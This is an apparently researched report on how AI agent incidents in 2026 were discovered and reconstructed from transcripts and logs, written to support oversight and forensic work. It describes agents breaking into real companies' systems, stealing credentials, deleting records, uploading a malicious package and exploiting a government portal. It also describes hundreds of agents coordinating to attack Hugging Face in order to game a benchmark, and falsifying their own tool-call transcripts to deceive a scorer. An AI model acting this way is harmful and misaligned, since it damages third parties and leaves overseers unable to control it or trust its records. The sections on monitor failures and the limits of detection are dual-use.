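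The guidance recommends keeping a baseline up to date and sending detailed logs to a central store, separate from the main network, where nobody can alter them. The baseline estimates P, the distribution under honest behaviour. The central store keeps a longer series of logs and lets defenders compare them across systems, which can increase the distance between P and Q. The agencies warn that none of this is foolproof. According to *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026), they were still recommending baselines and log collection in April 2026.

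The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* suggests that Volt Typhoon's activity never exactly matched honest behaviour. It would have looked abnormal if anyone had compared it with the victims' usual business. The same guidance says that many anomalies, such as a login at an unusual hour, turn out to be innocent. It adds that some incidents take up to 18 months to discover and that default log retention periods are often too short. Even 18 months of logs would not reach back to the start of a five-year intrusion.

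In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a newer network that Volt Typhoon used to hide where its connections came from. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the group began building it before December 2023. Connections passed through up to six hijacked devices or virtual networks and never followed the same route twice. The researchers still found a pattern that recurred across the routes, according to *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026). A victim would normally see only the last device in its own chain, but Lumen carries traffic for many networks and could compare routes.

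## AI incidents found in stored transcripts

The researchers who tracked Volt Typhoon had to work from what the group left on other people's machines. An AI agent's developer often has a full transcript of the agent's actions, which is better evidence. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI searched their stored transcripts and found that agents had acted on other organisations' systems in ways the owners had not reported.

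### Four break-ins during security tests

The four Claude incidents began in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

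Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and opened a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in its fuller September report that the model also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside machines had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

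An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then looked for another target, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a real company's systems, but stopped when it recognised the company's name. The earliest incident was in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

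Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to notice the problem. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. The victims could also have watched their own systems. PyPI came closest to noticing in real time, because its software detected the package as a threat. But removing the package did not reveal the test behind it, and Anthropic told PyPI about the incident after Anthropic's own search.

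### What the searches found and missed

Anthropic began its July search after the disclosure that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of them. It saw enough on the first day to stop all its cybersecurity tests. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations.

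The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which helps to explain why Anthropic's earlier practice of reviewing a sample had not been enough. A random 10% sample of the runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six. Its chance of covering all three incidents would have been about 0.3%, or (1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.1 × 0.1, because one incident occurred in four runs and the other two in one run each. Reviewers would also have had to recognise an incident when they read the transcript.

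The July search addressed a specific question and covered a much larger set of transcripts, but it was hurried. Anthropic relied on AI agents for the searching, and they missed the transcripts that included the January break-in. Staff found those transcripts in August because they were gathering material for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and not because anyone had a new suspicion about the January run.

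Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to security and many training runs. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

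Finding four known cases is only a modest test of a search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), assuming it has the same independent chance of recognising each one. The result would therefore be surprising from such a search, but it doesn't rule one out. The test is weaker still if Anthropic designed the search with the known cases in mind.

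### The revised account of motives

In July Anthropic accepted, based on the models' written reasoning, that they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without prompting. By September Anthropic had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

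Much of the new evidence came from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed the result of each tool call, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled results that way in about 1% of its actions, described them as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%. The model could recognise the evidence in isolation, but it interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

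The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, after editing the latest results to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, whether or not the results had been edited. When told outright that its machine was live on the public internet, it stopped uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to do it.

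A third experiment tested whether the model kept going because it had already started. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely.

The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after reruns. When the researchers restarted it from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might have stopped later in other cases, because a small chance at each step adds up over a long run, but Anthropic could not tell.

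Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was permitted because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model significantly less likely to proceed.

These results are evidence of the two faults that Anthropic named at the end of August and now calls biased reasoning and recklessness. They don't show whether Mythos 5 knew that its stated belief was wrong. When researchers paused the run and asked about possible harm, the model admitted that harm was possible in 27% of answers if they described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. A tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions gave signs of "this is real" at 44 of 234 actions where the model was calling its environment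 simulated. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

The reruns also have limits. They started from transcripts that already contained misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and AI models graded much of the output. Anthropic considers comparisons between conditions more reliable than any single percentage. It also trained the models it was investigating, so an outside check matters.

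METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers received employee-level access to internal systems in October. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December, so the account of the models' motives is still based on Anthropic's own work.

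### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had also started reviewing its stored runs after the Hugging Face incident. One discovery concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released through parliament on 23 November.

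The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

According to the email OpenAI later sent, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted data or set up continuing access.

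OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI waited another four weeks to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and that this was a mistake, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

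The emailed warning arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check. They began testing the claim on 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email.

It is less clear what Services Australia's own logs showed. The agency confirmed the weakness, but staff could have done that by testing the server, even if their records held no trace of the agent's visit. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. That answer suits a company that wants credit for reporting the breach, but the fact that the agency raised no concern with OpenAI for twelve weeks also supports it.

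It is also unclear why no alarm went off. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* contains some possible explanations. The portal was an old, standalone system for non-sensitive data, and the agent first approached it for routine access to statistics. The agent used a public page, so there was no stolen account or strange login to notice.

But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around. Web servers can log refused requests, so the logs may have contained a warning that nobody was watching for. Albanese announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, partly to find out which other government systems the agent had affected.

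Ministers at first described the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare and two other government sites as entirely normal, involving only public information. The later timeline lists the contact with the Institute as a failed attempt to get non-public data. Both accounts could be accurate, because a failed request may look like ordinary traffic in a website's log, while the transcript can show what the agent was trying to get.

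A thorough search can be expensive. By early October, OpenAI's models were helping to examine about 50 petabytes of data for its wider review, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

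The warning about Medicare took 84 days, but live monitoring has since shortened the delay in at least one case. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

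### The Philadelphia tip

The false tip to the Philadelphia police did less damage and looked more ordinary. Anyone may send a tip through the website, so sending one required no break-in or special permission. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

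At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal points out that the page had not described any suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

Officials have not explained why the tip was marked as spam. Had it got through, people would have vetted it, according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026). A careful reader might have noticed that the sender was matching somebody to a description that did not exist, and so had reason to doubt the tip, but this would not have revealed that an AI model had written it.

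The reason Anthropic found the submission in September is less clear than in the other cases. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its automated review of stored transcripts to most of its internal use of AI agents, so a routine check may have found it. Anthropic had also finished searching 481 million transcripts by 9 September, without publicly mentioning the tip. That search may still have found the tip, because Anthropic had said only that it found nothing else as serious as the break-ins, or the transcript may not have been in the collection.

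After Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, each side's evidence filled a gap in the other's. The transcript showed that a Claude model had written and submitted the text, and the police record confirmed that it had arrived and that nobody had acted on it. This is a simple example of cross-source correlation, the comparison of records kept by different organisations.

Anthropic's report of 9 October describes other acts that the affected organisations could easily have missed. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get public data that a local government supplied only for a fee. It found working access tokens in a settings file that the government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. The server's log may have recorded only a query with a valid token, but the transcript showed that the model was getting round the fee.

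Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, then found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands there. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy either failed to load or closed by accident. Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic notified each of the government agencies involved.

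### How long each discovery took

The table gives the dates for each case. Where Anthropic has published only the month, the intervals are ranges.

| Case | Act | Developer found it | Owner notified | From act to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three Claude break-ins found in July | April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days or more |
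| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 6 to 8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

In each case the developer found the act first and then told the owner of the affected system. The delay after discovery depended on people's decisions. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Services Australia, which could check the warning within a week of receiving it.

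The intervals probably make discovery look faster than it usually is, because the table includes only acts that have been found, and OpenAI's review would not have covered anything before November 2025. The cases are also not independent. The Hugging Face disclosure prompted the searches behind both the break-ins found in July and the Medicare case, so without it several of these acts might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

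### Agents with no known plan to hide

None of these models is known to have been trying to hide its actions from later reviewers. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four break-ins, Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to have been producing example content, and OpenAI's agent was looking for statistics. The cases are good evidence that stored transcripts can expose acts that nobody was watching, but much weaker evidence about whether they can expose an agent that expects its transcript to be read and behaves accordingly.

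Before it uploaded the package, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". An agent planning for a later review could have left that remark out. It would have had more trouble removing the network addresses from its tool calls, and those addresses were the kind of sign that the first stage of the large search looked for. But they help reviewers only if the agent has to connect to something it shouldn't. An agent could give a preferred supplier a few extra orders using only the systems it had permission to use.

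The deletions by Opus 4.7 show why it is useful for someone other than the victim to keep a record. Anthropic does not regard the deletions as an attempt to hide the attack. But if they had removed evidence of the break-in, the victim would have lost that evidence whatever the model's motive, and Anthropic would still have had the transcript.

A transcript can also mislead the person or program reading it, even without a known plan to deceive. Anthropic later tested new automated monitors on the break-ins. The monitors that relied on the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated.

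## The Hugging Face incident, where AI agents altered their own records

Some of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face put false entries into their transcripts, whereas Mythos 5 never altered its own. The incident is therefore a harder test of forensic reconstruction than the cases above.

### The attack and the first warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some of the usual safeguards off, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat,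 noticed each other's activity on a shared internal server, and began using part of it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark scored its tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that agents under test have reached the internet |
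| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared server |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic causes an outage, and OpenAI investigates and replaces the server |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests start the main message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop running at about 01:30 UTC, for unknown reasons |
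| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own side |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

People at OpenAI had foreseen parts of this. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report the discovery in May and OpenAI's admission that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. After the outage, OpenAI approved new tests on 7 July, and the agents had a message board again the next day.

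Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in its own records, unlike the owners of the systems in the Claude and Medicare cases. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that picks out unusual events and correlates them. The agents were still inside for about two and a half days, including a weekend, before the company cut them off. Accounts of the delay differ, but in both, the evidence existed before anyone acted on it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them into one serious alert during the attack. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system did combine them but failed to alert the staff on call.

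Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it, and its disclosure of 16 July says that the model behind the attack was still unknown. OpenAI detected suspicious activity three days later, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). It had the agents' transcripts but had not previously connected them with the break-in at Hugging Face.

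### Hugging Face's reconstruction

On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed technical timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The reconstruction started from logs on a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Its investigators worked out which commands the agents had run, then matched them with the records of Hugging Face's own platform. The agents had full control of the outside machine and could have changed its logs, so an action that appears in both places is much better established than one that appears only in the agents' logs. The total is a minimum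 because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

Investigators could not read some of the evidence at first because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the passwords, keys and other secrets that the agents had exposed. The investigators recovered the other 75% from the same logs once they had worked out the encoding.

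The number of actions also made the incident hard to reconstruct. The daily counts that noze reports add up to 17,613, matching the total in the interactive replay of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, and 44% of the actions fell on 11 July. Most actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so the few that mattered were mixed in with thousands that achieved nothing. Hugging Face considered reconstruction by hand impractical and used AI models, which did in hours what would usually take days.

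SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from a security training organisation, draws a more pessimistic lesson. The agents unintentionally left misleading evidence by filling the logs with their own musings and with benchmark code that resembled malicious software. *SEC536* therefore recommends rebuilding systems from clean copies over reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That is sensible advice for making a system safe again, but rebuilding does not show what the agents took. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and also separated real damage from decoy activity well enough to identify the five customer datasets that the agents had opened.

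A security company that took part in neither investigation also collected some of the same evidence. The agents had stored working files in two public repositories on Hugging Face. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the company's monitoring service catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510. The upload times cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The last upload was at 01:38 UTC on 12 July, within minutes of when OpenAI's transcripts show a large share of the agents stopping. The uploads could have ended for another reason, but the match is some evidence that both sets of times are right.

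Hugging Face's evidence showed what happened much better than it showed how many agents were responsible or why they did it. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company describing one agent that kept rebuilding its tools in a series of short-lived environments. OpenAI's transcripts show about 700 agents sharing their discoveries, which a victim could easily mistake for one persistent attacker.

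Hugging Face also inferred that the aim was to steal the benchmark's solutions. This was a real motive, but probably not the most common one. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. For about 60%, the main reason was to understand the scoring program, and for about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. The two aims often overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully.

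### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI gave them transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split up to share. About 63,000 were separate messages, and a few thousand more were probably among the entries the investigators could not classify.

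The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly because they had reported that their data were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 31 July | About 80, later 285 | Unknown | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | The same 285 | Roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack | Much of the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
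| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of activity on the board | Who wrote and read the messages, and that some transcripts contained false entries |

The investigators learned of the false entries only on the third visit. An earlier automated search for deception had missed them. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the published report would probably have contained nothing about successful tampering.

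### Matching messages to their authors

The investigators could use the message board to test whether OpenAI had supplied all the relevant transcripts. The tool call that posted each message should appear in its author's transcript, so a message with no matching tool call suggested that a transcript was missing or incomplete.

For the test, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments. For each one, an AI model searched all the transcripts for the matching tool call. Agents usually kept the same name on the board, which helped the search. A match also showed what the agent had been thinking when it wrote the message, which was useful because the messages were often too cryptic to understand alone.

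On the second visit, the test revealed a large gap. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned Hugging Face, and the search traced only three to their source. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which led to the estimate of roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. The rise from three to six shows that a match can fail because the search was poor, not only because a transcript is missing.

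OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by looking for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They found the exact tool call for 93, only the likely author for six, and no author for the last one. From this they estimated that agents in the collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board.

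The best estimate from these figures is 99%, but 100 messages is a small sample. If agents outside the collection had written 4.7% of all the messages, a sample of this size would still include at most one of theirs about 5% of the time. The sample is therefore good evidence that the figure is above 95%, but weak evidence for anything more exact. The lower figure, a bit over 90%, is the share of the board's activity that the transcripts record, and it is based mainly on the 93 exact matches.

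Both figures cover only the message board. An agent that never used it would not be in the collection and would have written no message showing that its transcript was missing. Some agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages agents exchanged through the shared server, and the investigators think only a small minority went through other services. The method worked well because these agents wrote to each other constantly, so it would not help with an agent that worked alone.

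### The falsified tool calls

Many agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. At least 20% of the agents in the collection expressed a clear interest in tampering, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differs from what happened.

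The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the transcript shows a trivial command with an answer that the command could not have produced, and the agent then remarks in its chain of thought that the fake has worked. The agents also had to prepare each falsification through ordinary tool calls, which remained visible in the transcript. After that, an agent could have disguised what it did next, but it would have seen only results that also appeared in the transcript.

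The investigators searched separately for agents that planned to falsify their chain of thought and found no evidence of it. The reasoning therefore provided a second account of what an agent was doing, even where the tool calls were false, but it was useful only because the agents had not altered it.

Agents also tried to remove evidence afterwards. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which a different system recorded. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed or deleted an earlier part of its real transcript. Many agents wanted to, so the evidence survived mainly because it was stored out of their reach. CISA's advice to send logs to a separate store relies on the same protection.

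The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues also warn that they could have missed subtler or more extensive falsification, and that if it were successful enough, it might leave no sign in the transcript.

They give two reasons for thinking that no agent tampered with its records and erased all evidence of doing so. First, they found only simple tests, and they would expect to have seen some intermediate cases if agents had got as far as tampering that left no evidence. Second, they noticed no message in which an agent reported such a success, although they did not search thoroughly for one. Both reasons are fairly persuasive for agents that shared each advance with hundreds of others, but they would be much weaker for an agent that kept its methods to itself.

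Records from outside OpenAI offer a stronger check. If an agent disguised a request to Hugging Face in its own transcript, Hugging Face would still have received the real request and may have logged it. Comparing the two sets of records entry by entry might therefore expose the disguise. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from data OpenAI supplied, and took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. Even a full comparison would not expose a disguised action that stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

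The tampering was also aimed at the scorer, not at people like them. That was the agents' stated purpose in every case they saw. An AI-run search for attempts to deceive humans found only rare and fairly weak examples, such as harmless-sounding descriptions on malicious submissions to Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence about agents that tamper with records to pass a test, but much weaker evidence about agents that expect a forensic investigation.

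### Evidence lost by accident

Accidents affected more of the transcripts than the known tampering did. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment that sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its memory and transcript. The investigators estimated that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

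The messages an agent had posted survived a reset because they were on a different machine. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. It wrote two of the six messages for which the investigators could name a likely author but could not find the tool call. Other transcripts end too soon. Three messages in the sample appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts stop.

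Resets also make deliberate deletion harder to rule out, because an agent that caused a reset would have erased the record of doing so. Some agents tried to cause one, and one agent considered it as a way to get rid of an incriminating entry. The investigators are still fairly confident that no agent had succeeded by 13 July, because the agents discussed their many failed attempts on the board.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate times for the start and end of a run. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators instead estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as in a reply from a website, and spaced the actions evenly between those moments.

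They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. Most of the known times were close together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in the stretches where an agent rarely saw a clock. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes.

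Such errors hardly matter for the general course of a five-day incident, but they matter more when deciding which agent did something first. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. The investigators now suspect that the recorded time was wrong, that the transcript was out of order, or that the act was not tampering.

The most complete loss of records came on 6 July, when, after the outage, OpenAI replaced the shared server to close a security hole. The agents had also used the old server for messages, and OpenAI states that the replacement erased them all. The investigators saw no messages from between 26 June and 6 July, and only one transcript from before the replacement, which belonged to the agent thought to have gained administrator access first. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from those days, but they could not check this.

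### Limits on what the investigators could examine

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions the investigators had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

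The end date matters most for the findings on tampering. After 13 July the agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI covers in its technical report. By 19 July they had access that probably let them edit or delete messages on the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much, since they had little reason to and had failed before. But the investigators had no transcripts from those six days, so their finding that no agent successfully deleted its past applies only to the earlier period, when the agents had less power to do it.

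OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers have to trust them on this, and OpenAI's own report is little help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning.

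The three investigators also faced some outside pressure. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its computing services for free. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledge they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

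About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. So nobody could rerun it, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5, to test, for example, whether the agents would have falsified more if they had expected people to read their transcripts.

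## Experiments on reconstructing what an AI agent did

Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how many falsified transcripts they had missed, because nobody had a complete account of what the agents did. In an experiment, researchers already know what the agent did and can score an investigator's reconstruction against it. In the experiments published so far, researchers give the investigator an incident and a set of records. These experiments therefore test the fourth step of a reconstruction, connecting a trace with an act, but provide little evidence about whether the records would have survived or whether anyone would have looked.

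### Correct answers and supported answers

An investigator can give the right answer without having the evidence for it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, measured how often AI readers do this. They used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a test in which an agent handles payments at a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had to list the inputs it was relying on by short labels such as "in-3". Of the 96 runs, 64 had a suitable action. In each of these, a fixed rule selected one action and one value in it, such as an account number. A program then worked out the correct answers from the full records.

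Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions about each case, including which earlier records contained the value and which of those records the agent had cited. At first the models had the tool log and the agent's labels, but no table linking each label to a record. In 28 of the 64 cases, the citation question was unanswerable without that table, and the correct response was to say so.

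In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account printed on it and cited "in-3". Sonnet correctly answered that the agent had cited the bill, but nothing Sonnet had been given linked that label to the bill. When the researchers added the table that did, Sonnet gave the same answer, which the evidence now supported. The results for the 28 cases follow.

| Reader | Supported answers | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were true |
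|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet without the table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet with the table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna without the table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna with the table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Across all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's true answers about citations from 46 to 49, but it raised the number of responses that the evidence justified from 26 to 49. A score that counted only true answers would have hidden most of this improvement. Sonnet probably guessed well because the agents usually cited the obvious record. If an agent cited a different record to mislead its readers, the same guesses would produce false findings.

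A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified response in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Each AI reader made 15 mistakes even with the table, so an ordinary program is the better tool for narrow questions like these. In a separate comparison, adding the agent's own account of its actions to the tool log did not help in finding the value. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63.

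The experiment covered 13 tasks at one simulated bank, and each reader answered only once per condition. No human investigators took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained examiner would guess less.

### What one assistant leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for traces of an agent's actions across a whole computer. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can run commands or send email. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed a series of actions, and saved a copy of the disk before and after each one. Comparing the copies showed which files each action had changed.

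The researchers sort the evidence into five classes: the model's reasoning, the agent's identity and settings, its stored knowledge, its communications, and its actions. The session transcript contributes to all five. It records each tool call with its arguments and result, so an investigator can usually establish what the agent did and in what order. If the user deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but renames it and removes it from an index.

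The separate runtime log also records tool calls. A call that appears there but not in the transcript suggests someone has tampered with the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when its logger next starts, so an investigator who arrives a week later may have no log to compare with the transcript.

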